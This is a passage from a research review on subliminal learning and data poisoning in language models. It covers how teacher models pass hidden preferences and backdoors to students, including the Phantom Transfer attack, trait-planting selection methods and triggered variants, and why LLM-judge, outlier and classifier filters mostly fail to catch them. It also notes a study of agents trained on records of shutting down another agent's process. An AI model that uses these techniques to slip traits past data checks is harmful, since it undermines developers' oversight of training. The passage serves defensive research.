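In *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Zur, Loftus and colleagues proposed that certain tokens are entangled. A language model scores each token it could write by comparing that token's output vector with the model's internal state. There are far more tokens than the vectors have dimensions, so many of the vectors overlap, and raising the probability of "owl" can also raise that of "087". A teacher model that favors owls would then write "087" more often, and a student model that learned to do the same would become more likely to write "owl".

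*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) supports this account with a controlled test. The researchers gave a teacher model a favourite digit, trained a student model on the teacher's number sequences, and varied how much the preferred token's output vector overlapped with those of related tokens. The preference did not appear without overlap, and greater overlap generally raised the token's score more (a rank correlation of 0.73).

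However, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* that a preference still transfers when the student trains only on tokens that are not entangled with it. Some evidence for entanglement is also ambiguous. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) points out that an animal and a number can become more or less likely together in a model's output without having similar output vectors, and that neither this correlation nor vector similarity shows what controls the model's answer.

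Schrodi and colleagues instead traced the effect to divergence tokens, the rare positions where teachers with different preferences would write different tokens. For example, a teacher that loves owls and one that loves cats might continue most of a list identically, but one would write a 3 where the other would write a 7. When the team excluded these positions from the training loss, the preference no longer transferred.

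*Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* tested a different trait and found some support for both accounts. The teachers favoured one answer letter in multiple-choice questions. The bias passed to students in seven of the eight models, although the shift was never much more than 10 percentage points. In Qwen2.5-7B, excluding divergence tokens cut the shift to a quarter of its size, which was within the noise, and the degree of entanglement predicted which letters transferred best. The two accounts are compatible, since entanglement could be one reason why teachers diverge at particular tokens.

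### What the student learns from them

Steering vectors may partly explain how a student model picks up its teacher's liking for an animal from digits. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its activations. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the teacher's system prompt acts much like such a vector. The vector makes the teacher talk about cats and also changes the digits it writes in meaningless ways. A filter removes the talk of cats but leaves the changes to the digits. The student can reproduce those changes by learning the vector, and it then acquires the liking for cats as well.

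To test this, the team measured the average shift that the cat prompt caused in the teacher's activations. When they removed this shift while the teacher was writing, the lists passed on almost none of the preference. When they dropped the prompt and added the shift directly, the lists passed on the preference. The students' activations had also shifted in a similar direction, and reversing that shift in the students removed more than half of the preference.

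As the theory also predicted, across 16 animals, the preferences that a steering vector could induce in Qwen were mostly the ones that transferred through numbers. Preferences for rabbits, frogs, giraffes and raccoons were neither induced by steering nor transferred. Blank and colleagues do not claim to explain the whole effect, because adding the student's vector to the original model did not fully reproduce the student's preference for cats. They also believed that the effect required low-rank training and an optimiser such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately, but later experiments in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* produced it without either, given more data.

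Hadley and Gultepe asked why a model's preference for an animal affects the digits it writes. A model that prefers cats might write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives, or the link might be an accident of the model's weights. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken meaningful associations and create more accidental ones. The shift in animal preferences became 1.9 times as large in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as large in Llama 3.1 8B. Accidental links can therefore transmit a preference, but this was a single type of test and doesn't establish that they account for most of the transfer in an unmodified model.

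The two teams disagree about steering vectors. Hadley and Gultepe found that students imitated a vector only if the teacher's bias had come from one. When the bias came from a system prompt, the student's activations did not resemble their cat vector, and a vector trained directly on the lists failed to pass on the preference. Some of the disagreement may arise because Hadley and Gultepe built their vector from requests such as "Tell me about cat", while Blank and colleagues used the shift caused by the system prompt. The teams also used different models. Neither difference explains why the directly trained vector failed, so the steering account is well supported for Qwen but less so for other models.

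### Why a shared base model seemed necessary

If accidental links carry the preference, they should have little effect on a model with different weights. Blank and colleagues tested this by measuring how well a steered model predicts biased lists of numbers. Steering a model with its own vector made its own lists easier to predict. But steering OLMo towards the same trait made Qwen's lists harder for OLMo to predict, so training OLMo on those lists would not push it towards the trait.

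Both Schrodi and colleagues and *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* report weak transfer between different base models even through numbers, so a shared base model is not strictly necessary. Draganov and colleagues' Phantom Transfer attack, which used ordinary prose, passed traits between unrelated models more readily.

### Choosing existing pairs instead of writing new ones

Logit-Linear Selection (LLS), the data selection method from *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, weakens the case for a shared base model further, because no biased teacher writes any of the text. For a prompt p with a preferred reply r⁺ and a rejected reply r⁻, the score under a system prompt s is:

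score = [log P(r⁺ | p, s) − log P(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log P(r⁺ | p) − log P(r⁻ | p)]

The first bracket is the model's preference for r⁺ when the system prompt tells it to love owls, and the second is its preference without that prompt. If two replies about a leaking tap have log probabilities of −40.0 and −42.0 without the owl prompt, and −40.3 and −42.4 with it, the gap grows from 2.0 to 2.1 and the score is 0.1. The student then trains, without the system prompt, on the highest-scoring pairs.

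The method rests on an approximation that Aden-Ali and colleagues call log-linearity:

log P(r | p, s) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(p, r)

The vector φ(s) describes the system prompt, and ψ(p, r) describes the prompt and reply. Vectors with about 10,000 dimensions are enough to capture much of a model's behaviour. The owl prompt moves φ in some direction, and a pair's score measures how far the difference between the ψ vectors of its two replies points in that direction. Training on many pairs should move the model roughly along the sum of these differences.

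For example, suppose each pair has two components, one for owls and one for something unrelated. Three selected pairs are (0.1, 2), (0.1, −3) and (0.1, 1). In each pair, the unrelated component is at least ten times as large in magnitude, so a reader would see nothing about owls. But the three pairs sum to (0.3, 0) because the unrelated components cancel.

The same thing happens on a larger scale. If 10,000 selected pairs each contribute 0.1 to the owl component, the total is 1,000. Their unrelated components, if random with a standard deviation of 2, usually add up to only about 200 in either direction. In a random selection, where owl components of 0.1 and −0.1 are equally common, the owl total would usually be around 10 in either direction.

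Number lists written under the owl prompt are also more probable, on average, with that prompt than without it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* reports an average loss on such lists of 0.516 with Qwen's default system prompt and 0.410 with the animal prompts that produced them.

Aden-Ali and colleagues used LLS to make models like an animal, reply in Spanish or adopt the persona of an evil ruler. They first removed examples directly related to the target behaviour, so the students that learned to reply in Spanish had trained on a dataset with no Spanish in it. The effects also transferred between model families. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, subsets chosen to promote sycophancy or misalignment also affected models other than the one used to choose them.

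A lecture by one of the LLS researchers explains this by assuming that different models have similar ψ vectors, so a pair that points towards owls in one model does so in another. The assumption cannot hold equally well for all text, since number lists transfer poorly between models. Some selected pairs may also have had faint thematic links to the target that the removal step missed. Either way, a student can acquire a trait without sharing the selector's weights, and a developer cannot make distillation safe just by using a teacher from another model family.

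The effect of the preference pairs depends on the training settings. Preference tuning usually includes a penalty for departing from the original model. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, student models barely acquired the trait when this penalty was weak, and a stronger penalty increased the transfer. A dataset that looks harmless in one developer's trial run can therefore still change the model of another developer who uses different settings.

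### Signals in preference labels

LLS selects from pairs that already have labels, but a biased judge can pass on a preference by assigning the labels, even if an unbiased model wrote every reply. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral Qwen2.5-7B write five number lists for each prompt. A second copy of the model, acting as judge, scored each list by how much more probable it was under a system prompt about loving cats than under a neutral one. The student trained on pairs with the highest-scoring list as the preferred answer and the lowest-scoring list as the rejected one.

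Magistrali and colleagues measured how much probability the student gave to each of five animals in multiple-choice questions. Preference tuning raised its score for cats by 5.47 points compared with a control. Students trained by Cloud and colleagues' original method, in which a biased teacher writes the lists, gained 6.52 points on the same test. Swapping the labels, so that the student learned to prefer the rejected lists, lowered its score for cats to 7.87 points below the control.

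The researchers describe the labels as a channel of one bit per sample. That understates the judge's influence, because the judge also chose which two of the five lists to use. There are 20 ways to pick a preferred and a rejected list from five, which is about 4.3 bits. But the swapped version used the same pairs, so the 13.34-point difference between the two students came only from the labels.

The effect was weaker for pandas, and ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred lists changed the score for cats by less than one point. The judge in the main experiment also gave exact probabilities for each list, whereas many developers ask a judge to write down which answer is better. The evidence for written judgments is still preliminary. The finding matters most for developers who buy preference labels or use someone else's model to produce them, because a filter that reads only the replies would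 check only text written by the unbiased model.

### Three places where the signal can sit

In number lists, much of the signal seems to sit in divergence tokens, the points where the teacher would have written something different if it had different preferences. Removing those tokens would stop the transfer, but a defender can find them only by making that comparison, which requires access to the teacher and some idea of the trait. Discarding whole samples is a poor substitute, because every sample that contains a divergence token may be otherwise normal. Cloud and colleagues found that shuffling the numbers in each list also destroyed the signal, but a developer can't do the same with the words of an essay.

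In ordinary prose, the signal may be in wording and framing, such as a slightly warmer tone towards one country. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* summarises follow-up work on the Phantom Transfer data, in which people and LLM judges could often identify the hidden preference by reading the text, even though filters had removed direct references. These faint traces of meaning would also explain why the attack works across model families. A content filter has the best chance here, but it has to treat very mild evidence as suspicious, and many clean samples would contain similar wording.

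The signal can also lie only in the distribution of the whole dataset, as with LLS and biased labels. If 10,000 pairs each contribute 0.1 towards a trait, discarding any 1,000 of them lowers the total by only 10%. A defender who already suspected the trait could calculate the same scores as the attacker and notice that nearly all of them were positive. Without a suspected trait to test for, a filter that judges samples separately has no basis for removing any of them. Adding more data of the same kind would strengthen the trait.

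## How sample filters fared against hidden traits

Draganov and colleagues tested whether ten filters could catch a trait in ordinary prose, using their Phantom Transfer attack. A teacher model, either Google's Gemma-3-12B or OpenAI's GPT-4.1, answered the 52,000 instructions in Alpaca in as few words as possible. It was instructed to favour one of four targets: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin or the United Kingdom. The team then removed answers that overtly referred to the target. Most of the remaining answers look unremarkable. For example, one of the Catholicism datasets gives Madrid as the capital of Spain and Leonardo da Vinci as the world's most famous painter.

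The team fine-tuned four students on these answers: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B, an open model from the research institute AI2. Each student answered 50 questions about its favourite religion, president, historical leader or country. The attack success rate, the share of answers that named the target, averaged 51% for datasets written by Gemma-3 and 37% for those written by GPT-4.1. Students trained on unbiased short answers from the same teachers named the target less than 1% of the time.

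The team applied these ten filters to Gemma-3's datasets:

- random removal of 10% of the samples, as a control
- a word-count filter, in an ordinary and an oracle version
- an LLM judge, in an ordinary and an oracle version
- activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE and an isolation forest
- a classifier trained on samples of the poison itself

An oracle defence uses information about the attack's method and target that a real defender would not have. The oracle word-count filter compared each dataset with the same teacher's unbiased answers. The oracle judge received a description of the attack and a list of signs to look for, such as mentions of the Pope or Latin phrases.

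### How much the filters removed

The table shows the share of samples that the word-count filters and judges removed. A dash means that the team gave no figure.

| Samples | LLM judge | LLM judge (oracle) | Word counts | Word counts (oracle) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison in a standard backdoor dataset | 100% | – | 100% | – |
| Clean short answers | 7.8% | – | 3.6% | – |
| Catholicism | 0.3% | 1.4% | 4.1% | 4.4% |
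| Reagan | 0.1% | 2.3% | 4.3% | 4.4% |
| Stalin | 1.1% | 2.8% | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| UK | 1.2% | 5.8% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

The biased teacher wrote every answer in the last four datasets, so every sample counts as poison and the removal rate equals the true-positive rate. No filter removed more than 6% of the samples. The word-count filter's threshold allowed it to remove about 5% of clean data, and it removed about the same share here. Many of the samples it flagged contained computer code, which is unrelated to Catholicism.

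The ordinary judge removed a smaller share of the poisoned answers than of the clean ones. In the Catholicism dataset, it flagged randomly generated passwords and a headline announcing the death of a living actor. The oracle judge's choices were more relevant. In the Catholicism data, it flagged an answer that gave "Latin" as the language of the first printing press, and in the UK data, one that gave "Tea. Rain." as two examples of a liquid.

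LLM judges can detect some other kinds of hidden messages. The team also reconstructed two attacks in which harmless-looking answers encode the solutions to multiple-choice questions. An oracle judge based on GPT-5 and given the codebook removed all 1,035 encoded samples and none of the 1,035 ordinary ones. Every poisoned sample in those attacks contained a complete and distinctive pattern, whereas an answer of "Madrid" contains none, because an unbiased teacher would write the same.

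The way the team built the datasets also made a low removal rate likely. Before any defence ran, an LLM judge similar to the oracle judge, with a similar list of signs, had discarded the answers it found suspicious, so the oracle judge was rereading text that had passed much the same test. The experiment doesn't show how well a judge would do with a biased teacher's unscreened output, which would contain more obvious clues. The students still acquired the trait after both rounds of screening, which is the more informative result.

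### Attack success after filtering

The next table gives the attack success rate for GPT-4.1 Mini, the only student that the team tested with all ten filters.

| Filter | UK | Stalin | Reagan | Catholicism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% | 36% | 59% | 78% | 66% |
| Word counts | 36% | 59% | 84% | 72% |
| Word counts (oracle) | 34% | 57% | 84% | 68% |
| LLM judge | 34% | 47% | 62% | 74% |
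| LLM judge (oracle) | 32% | 55% | 68% | 46% |
| Activation clustering | 30% | 49% | 64% | 56% |
| Spectral signatures | 36% | 65% | 78% | 72% |
| SPECTRE | 36% | 57% | 82% | 56% |
| Isolation forest | 32% | 76% | 68% | 50% |
| Trained classifier | 36% | 0% | 56% | 34% |

The classifier stopped one of the four attacks, and no other filter stopped any. The other student models gave similar results. With the pro-Reagan data, the attack success rate after random removal was 98% on Gemma-3 and 80% on GPT-4.1, compared with 96% and 64% after filtering with the oracle judge. With the UK data on GPT-4.1, the success rate was higher with the oracle judge (56%) than with random removal (50%).

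Small differences in these figures mean little, because the team trained each combination only once. With 50 questions, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and training adds more variation. OLMo-2 named Stalin in 2% of its answers after training on the whole Stalin dataset, but in 35% after the team removed a random tenth of it. Removing a tenth of the poisoned data should not strengthen an attack, so most of that difference is probably noise.

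Averages across students and targets are more reliable. Over all 16 pairs, the success rate was 55.7% after random removal, between 51.6% and 53.3% after the two word-count filters and the ordinary judge, and 47.7% after the oracle judge. The oracle judge probably had a small real effect, since its success rate was lower than random removal's in 14 of the 16 pairs. However, the pairs are not fully independent, because all four students trained on the same filtered datasets. The oracle judge removed about 3% of the samples on average, and success was about a seventh lower than after random removal. The samples it flagged may have carried more than their share of the trait, but most of the trait still passed to the students without those samples.

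Filtering can also redirect a trait instead of weakening it. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, a forum post about an early version of the attack, the same team compared students trained on keyword-filtered data with students whose data an LLM judge had also filtered. With the judge, students named Catholicism as a favourite much less often, but many preferred Eastern Orthodoxy instead. Students trained on pro-Stalin data often preferred Lenin. The later experiments include a broader measure that also counts these related answers. On that measure, GPT-4.1 scored 92% on Catholicism after the oracle judge and 88% after random removal, so the judge made no visible difference.

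The students trained on Gemma-3's poisoned answers also did worse on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark. GPT-4.1 Mini scored between 23% and 36%, compared with 56% after training on Gemma-3's clean answers. The gap was smaller when GPT-4.1 was the teacher, with scores of 56% to 63% after training on poisoned answers and 70% after training on clean ones. The cause is unclear, but the poisoned answers seem to have differed from the clean ones in more than their attitude to the target. A developer with a clean training run for comparison might notice the lower scores.

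### Methods with no clean samples to compare

Activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE and isolation forests need most of the data to be clean, but these datasets were fully poisoned. Activation clustering may have separated code from prose, or long answers from short ones. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether these methods could find a biased teacher's answers mixed in with other people's.

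The appendices do not fill this gap. One experiment mixed answers from Gemma-3 and GPT-4.1 in equal parts, but both teachers favoured the same target. GPT-4.1 Mini then named the target in 44% of its answers for the UK and Catholicism and 22% for Reagan. The team tested filtering on a mix of poisoned and clean answers only for the triggered version of the attack, where half of the data was clean. It used the oracle judge in that test.

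Still, a fully poisoned dataset is realistic. A developer might have one teacher model answer every question in a fine-tuning set, and if that teacher has a hidden trait, the set has no clean majority. The failure of outlier methods is then a practical problem for the developer, not just a flaw in the test.

### The classifier trained on real poison

The classifier was trained on samples of the same four attacks it had to detect, an advantage no real defender would have. The team fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B to sort samples into five classes, one for clean answers and one for each target, using 12,000 samples per class. The filter then discarded every sample the classifier did not label clean.

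However, the classifier was not very accurate. Draganov and colleagues report its accuracy on new samples as roughly 30% in the main text and 40% in an appendix, compared with 20% for guessing. Its failure against three of the attacks is therefore weak evidence about what a better classifier could do. But any classifier that judges samples one at a time would be limited, because many short factual answers would be identical in the clean and poisoned datasets.

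Its one success, against the Stalin data, is doubtful too. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) reused the published datasets and noticed that Gemma-3's Stalin dataset seemed to be a copy of GPT-4.1's. Even without a filter, GPT-4.1's Stalin answers barely worked as an attack, with a success rate of 0% on GPT-4.1 Mini and at most 2% on any student.

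If the classifier experiment used that copy, the attack would have failed anyway, and the 0% in the table would not be evidence that the filter worked. The classifier also recognised the Stalin class much better than the others, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.60, compared with 0.26 to 0.42 for the other four classes. This could be because the Stalin samples came from a different teacher with its own writing style. But the mix-up may have affected only the published files, so the classifier may still have worked.

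### Why the poisoned share mattered

Phantom Transfer's success depended on the share of poisoned samples in the dataset, whereas the success of the backdoors in the 250-document study depended largely on the number of poisoned documents. The team's follow-up post, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, reports that 2,000 poisoned samples mixed with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 mixed with 6,000, both 40% poisoned.

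A comment on the post offers a plausible explanation. Clean data almost never contains a rare trigger, so the model doesn't learn from it how to behave when the trigger appears. A general trait affects answers on every subject, so clean answers counteract it.

Suppose a biased teacher uses the word "steadfast" in 3% of its answers and an unbiased one uses it in 1%. A student that imitates a mixture with 40% biased answers will learn to use it in 1.8% of its answers (0.4 × 3% + 0.6 × 1%). That rate is the same for 5,000 samples as for 10,000, although the student can estimate it more accurately from the larger set. For a backdoor, the relevant rate is measured only among samples that contain the trigger. If all of those are poisoned, adding clean data without the trigger doesn't change the rate.

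This makes the attack impractical for someone who can only add a few comments to the web, but not for someone who controls the teacher behind a whole dataset. It also means the defender can dilute the trait with clean data instead of filtering, though Draganov and colleagues point out that this requires enough data from a trusted source.

A filter could also remove most of a fully poisoned dataset without helping, because everything it leaves is still poisoned. This seems to have happened with the UK data, where the trained classifier left 4,266 samples, fewer than for any other target, and the attack success rate was 36%, the same as after random removal. A filter can lower the poisoned share only if the dataset contains clean samples and the filter keeps a larger proportion of them than of the poisoned ones.

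### Open-ended questions and short answers

A teacher's bias can influence its answers to some questions more than others. The team had GPT-5.1-mini rate how open-ended each prompt was, from 0 (a single right answer) to 1 (almost any thoughtful response would satisfy it). Poisoned answers to open-ended prompts had the strongest effect, while answers about arithmetic and basic facts had a much weaker one. A teacher asked for the probability of rolling a four has to write 1/6 whatever its preferences, but those preferences can influence which of thousands of possible metaphors for helplessness it chooses.

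The closed questions may still have contributed to the attack. A dataset of half open-ended poison and half closed poison worked better than one in which clean samples replaced the closed half. The team concluded that even closed questions carry some poison. A commenter suggested instead that the closed answers were neutral and that the clean samples weakened the attack by counteracting the open-ended poison.

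A dataset in which an unbiased teacher answers the same closed questions can help distinguish the two explanations. Success should fall if the poisoned answers carried some of the trait and stay about the same if they were neutral.

The filters were tested on short answers, which limits how far the results apply. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* explains that short answers leave less text to hide a preference in, which should make the data easier to filter. Longer answers might therefore carry a stronger trait, but they would also give a judge more evidence, so it is hard to say whether the filters would do better or worse on essays or long conversations.

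### The dispute over what the poison consists of

Readers of the first post objected that the text still contained traces of the targets, and the post listed some of the most obvious. The data favouring New York City, a fifth target, recommended better public transport as a response to climate change. The UK data compared winter to "a grey, tweed cloak", and the Catholicism data compared a student's feelings about homework to "a thorny crown".

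One commenter proposed calling this "subtle generalization" and keeping the term "subliminal learning" for effects that do not transfer between models. On this view, the student picks up real-world associations, such as the one between tweed and Britain. The commenter expected that a different model could learn to detect these associations, whereas the signal in a list of numbers might be detectable only by the model that wrote it.

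Another commenter tested this by giving Claude Opus 4.5 the first 1,000 samples of each dataset, without the overt examples, and a copy of the post with the target's name blanked out. Claude identified the UK and New York City, guessed Russia for Stalin, and failed on Catholicism and Reagan. The team had already run a similar test without explaining the attack, and Claude recognised the Stalin dataset but not the UK or New York City ones. These were informal tests with very few attempts, but they suggest that a strong model can sometimes find a theme by reading many samples together. Draganov and colleagues did not test human reviewers, so it is unknown whether people could do the same.

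*Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* answers the objection. Removing the overt samples with the oracle judge did not stop the transfer, although it should have if those samples carried the trait. Having another model reword every answer also failed to stop it, which would not be expected if the exact wording carried the trait. The team added that they could not point to the poison in the data even when they knew the target. They would consider an explanation satisfactory only if it let someone recognise a poisoned dataset without already knowing the target.

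Their argument does not rule out that thousands of faint clues carried the trait. The oracle judge removed between 1.4% and 5.8% of the samples, which shows that a few strong clues did not account for the whole effect, but one faint clue would rarely be enough for the judge to remove a sample. Draganov and colleagues now suggest that models may learn the same associations during pretraining, so that slight patterns of wording and framing point different models towards the same target. They leave open which features of the text are responsible.

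Jürß and Liò have since found such traces by averaging over whole datasets. They ran each answer through a sentence encoder, subtracted the average result for clean answers to the same prompt, and averaged the differences. They compared this average with 780 terms from Wikidata, a public database, and checked whether any of the 20 closest terms related to the target. A related term appeared for 97% of the datasets, with a false-positive rate of 7%, when the clean answers came from an unbiased version of the same teacher. The rates were 57% and 11% when they came from other models.

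This comes close to the team's standard, because the method can identify a target without a short list of candidates. But it often finds only the general category, and it confuses Reagan with Stalin and New York City with the UK. It also can't distinguish praise from criticism. Jürß and Liò tested it only on fully poisoned datasets.

The same study suggests that teachers express the same preference in different ways. Using simple word representations, Jürß and Liò found that the closest terms for GPT-4.1's UK data included "telly", "bloke" and "Mum", while those for Gemma-3's included "Antiques", "Vintage" and "Pub". A filter built around one teacher's vocabulary could therefore miss another's, even for the same target.

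Transfer between model families is further evidence for shared associations. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Qwen and Llama students trained on the same million number lists from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings, and the Llama student in only a few per cent. In Phantom Transfer, by contrast, training on Gemma-3's answers produced an average success rate of 63% in GPT-4.1 Mini and 52% in Gemma-3 itself.

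The results with GPT-4.1 as the teacher are less clear. GPT-4.1 as a student averaged 70%, while the other three students averaged between 14% and 35%. Part of the difference may be that GPT-4.1 learns such traits easily, since it was also fairly susceptible to Gemma-3's data, at 56%. But the teacher's data may also have carried a signal that only GPT-4.1 can pick up, in addition to the one that other models can pick up.

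### What the steering comparison leaves unexplained

Blank and colleagues attributed the transfer of animal preferences through numbers to the student learning a steering vector. Draganov and colleagues tested whether steering could reproduce Phantom Transfer. They had Gemma-3-4B answer 500 prompts with and without the biased instructions and averaged the differences in its middle-layer activations to get a steering vector. They then added this vector at several strengths while the model answered 10,000 Alpaca prompts, and trained Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2 on the unfiltered answers.

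The steered answers were overt. When asked why someone might visit a zoo, the teacher wrote about "the intricate beauty of God's creation". Yet the steered answers taught students the preference much less effectively than heavily screened answers from a teacher with biased instructions. On the broader measure, which counts any form of Christianity as a success for Catholicism, the success rate was below 20% in most settings and never exceeded 26%.

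The team called this result confusing, and nobody has fully explained it. The steering account predicts weaker transfer between different models, and the teacher here was smaller than the students. But success remained low when the team tried a 12-billion-parameter teacher, different layers and other targets. Hadley and Gultepe found that students of steered teachers differ internally from students of instructed teachers, so steering may be a poor substitute for an instruction. The students may also have learned to bring God into their answers without learning to name Catholicism as their favourite religion, but none of these experiments tested that.

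The comparison counts against the simplest explanation of Phantom Transfer, that a student's preference for the target grows with the number of references to it in the training data. A filter that scores samples by how openly they praise the target may therefore measure the wrong thing. The comparison does not refute the steering account, since Draganov and colleagues note that a vector built another way might work.

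### Other targets

Most of these experiments concerned a liking for something famous, and success varied greatly even among these. The team used GPT-4.1 Mini as the teacher to make datasets favouring 30 public figures, then trained Gemma-3 students of 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters on them. In the largest student, mentions rose by 54 percentage points for Neil Armstrong and 46 for Marie Curie. They rose by at least 10 points for only 11 of the 30 figures, and not at all for Pablo Picasso, George Orwell or Al Capone.

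The attack tended to work better for people the student already admired, but not dependably, because the untrained students also preferred Orwell to most of the others. Larger students were more susceptible, and only six people gained 10 points or more in each of the two smaller models. An attacker would therefore have to try a target to learn whether the attack works, and a defender could not assume that an unpopular target is safe.

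The method can also change what a model claims about itself. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on 5,000 poisoned samples claimed to be conscious in 56% of tests, compared with 16% after training on clean samples. For claims of superior intelligence, the rates were 100% and 10%. The team did not run the filters on these datasets.

*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) provides related evidence about harmful behaviour in *agents*, models that carry out tasks by taking actions. It describes fine-tuning a model on generated records of agents that sometimes did harmful things, such as shutting down another agent's process. Removing the harmful actions from the records did not make the trained model any less misaligned, but generating harmless records from the start did. Nobody had tried to hide a preference in this data, so a teacher's disposition can apparently survive a filter for harmful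 content even when no attacker has planned for the filter.

### A version with a trigger

Draganov and colleagues also made the trait depend on a cue. Half of the 50,000 samples were clean. In the other half, the questions were faintly associated with Reagan and the answers with Catholicism. After training, all four students mentioned Catholicism more often when a question about religion also named Reagan than when it named robotics or jazz. A reference to the United States had a smaller effect.

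The oracle judge did not prevent this, and questioning the trained models revealed less than it had for the version without a trigger. Clean data may also have offered less protection, because most clean questions would lack the association with Reagan and so would not counteract it.

The team could not make every combination work. When they reversed the roles and used Catholicism as the cue for favouring Reagan, the effect was much weaker. They do not explain why, so it is hard to predict which cues an attacker could use.

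## Rewriting every sample before training

A sample filter has to identify which samples are poisoned, which it usually can't do for hidden traits. A developer can avoid this step by having a language model rewrite the whole dataset, in the hope that the new wording removes whatever the poison depends on. Rewriting a clean sample does less harm than mistakenly filtering it out, because the sample stays in the dataset in different words.

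The published results seem to conflict. Rewriting greatly weakened several backdoors, but students trained on paraphrased Phantom Transfer data still acquired the hidden trait.

### Rewriting with benign examples

Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, tested several ways of rewriting fine-tuning data. Their own method, open-book benign rewriting, handles each sample in three steps:

1. Use a sentence encoder to find the three most similar samples in a trusted collection. The researchers used UltraFeedback, a public dataset of prompts and responses.
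2. Give the rewriter these three samples, the sample to rewrite, and a fixed instruction to remove any malicious intent.
3. Put the rewriter's output into the training set in place of the original.

The trusted samples show the rewriter what harmless text on a similar subject looks like. The closed-book version has the same instruction but no examples. A plain paraphraser receives only an instruction to paraphrase.

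The team tested five known backdoors, each of which makes a model comply with harmful requests that contain a trigger. For each backdoor, they fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on 800 samples, 400 of them poisoned. The table shows the average attack success rate over all models and backdoors, and includes two defences that do not rewrite the data.

| Defence | Attack success rate |
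|---|---|
| None | 74.6% |
| CROW (changes the training procedure) | 68.6% |
| CleanGen (replaces suspicious tokens as the trained model writes) | 49.0% |
| Plain paraphrasing | 41.0% |
| Closed-book rewriting | 40.2% |
| Open-book rewriting | 30.7% |

Open-book rewriting had the lowest backdoor success rate on three of the four models, and CleanGen was slightly better on Qwen2.5-7B. The backdoors still worked after open-book rewriting, with a success rate of 44.6% on Llama-3.1-8B. Some of the remaining success on the Qwen models may not come from the backdoors, because those models complied with 20% to 27% of harmful requests on a separate benchmark before poisoning.

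Half of the training data was poisoned. That share is unrealistic, but it matters less here than it would for an outlier filter, because the rewriter processes each sample separately and doesn't need a clean majority.

### The running cost

On one GPU, fine-tuning and testing Llama-3.1-8B took 4.7 minutes without a defence and 6.5 minutes with open-book rewriting. The rewriting took 1.1 minutes, and at that speed a million similar samples would take about a day on the same GPU. With CleanGen, fine-tuning and testing took 33.7 minutes because CleanGen slows down every answer the trained model generates.

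Rewriting pretraining data would take much more compute. A rewriter has to write a new version of the text as well as read it, so it needs about twice the compute of an LLM judge of the same size. Closed-book rewriting by a model as large as the one being trained would add about two thirds to the training compute. Open-book rewriting would add about 170% if the three retrieved examples were each as long as the original.

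Rewriting did little damage to clean data. Halloran and Bhatt fine-tuned the same four models on original and rewritten versions of LIMA and tested them on seven standard benchmarks. The average score fell for only one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, by less than 1%. However, in the backdoor tests they limited each rewritten sample to 256 tokens, which would cut most web pages short.

### What the theorem covers

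Halloran and Bhatt also offer a proof that benign examples make the rewriter's output safer. They assume that the rewriter is in one of two hidden states, benign (B) or malicious (M), and that the text it reads affects its output only by changing the probability of each state. For a sample x, Bayes' rule gives:

P(B | examples, x) / P(M | examples, x) = [P(examples | B) / P(examples | M)] × [P(B | x) / P(M | x)]

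Because the examples come from a benign collection, the proof assumes the first ratio on the right is greater than 1. If the two states are equally likely without the examples, and the examples are three times as likely under B as under M, the probability of the benign state rises from 50% to 75%.

A second theorem concerns the output. The examples raise the probability of a benign output by:

[P(benign output | B, x) − P(benign output | M, x)] × (the rise in the probability of B)

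These results show the direction of the effect but not its size, since a ratio of 1.001 would satisfy the assumption as well as a ratio of 3. The second proof also has a gap, because it shows only that the difference in brackets is not negative, while a strict improvement requires it to be positive.

The gap matters for poison that has no malicious content. One Phantom Transfer answer gives Madrid as the capital of Spain. Any faithful rewrite of it is benign in either state, so the difference in brackets is zero and the examples have no effect. The output is certain to be benign by the theorem's definition, but thousands of such answers may still pass on the preference.

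A planted opinion that Citroen is better than Renault is an intermediate case. The rewriter is instructed to remove false information and propaganda, but a single car recommendation is hard to recognise as either.

### Paraphrasing the Phantom Transfer answers

Draganov and colleagues tested rewriting on this kind of poison. They had GPT-5.1-mini paraphrase every answer in the four datasets written by Gemma-3, then trained the same four students. Each cell below gives the attack success rate after randomly removing 10% of the samples, followed by the rate after paraphrasing.

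| Student | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 64% → 44% | 80% → 60% | 33% → 8% | 50% → 44% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 66% → 32% | 78% → 24% | 59% → 22% | 36% → 52% |
| Gemma-3 | 58% → 46% | 98% → 70% | 18% → 8% | 48% → 30% |
| OLMo-2 | 64% → 40% | 72% → 46% | 35% → 27% | 32% → 22% |

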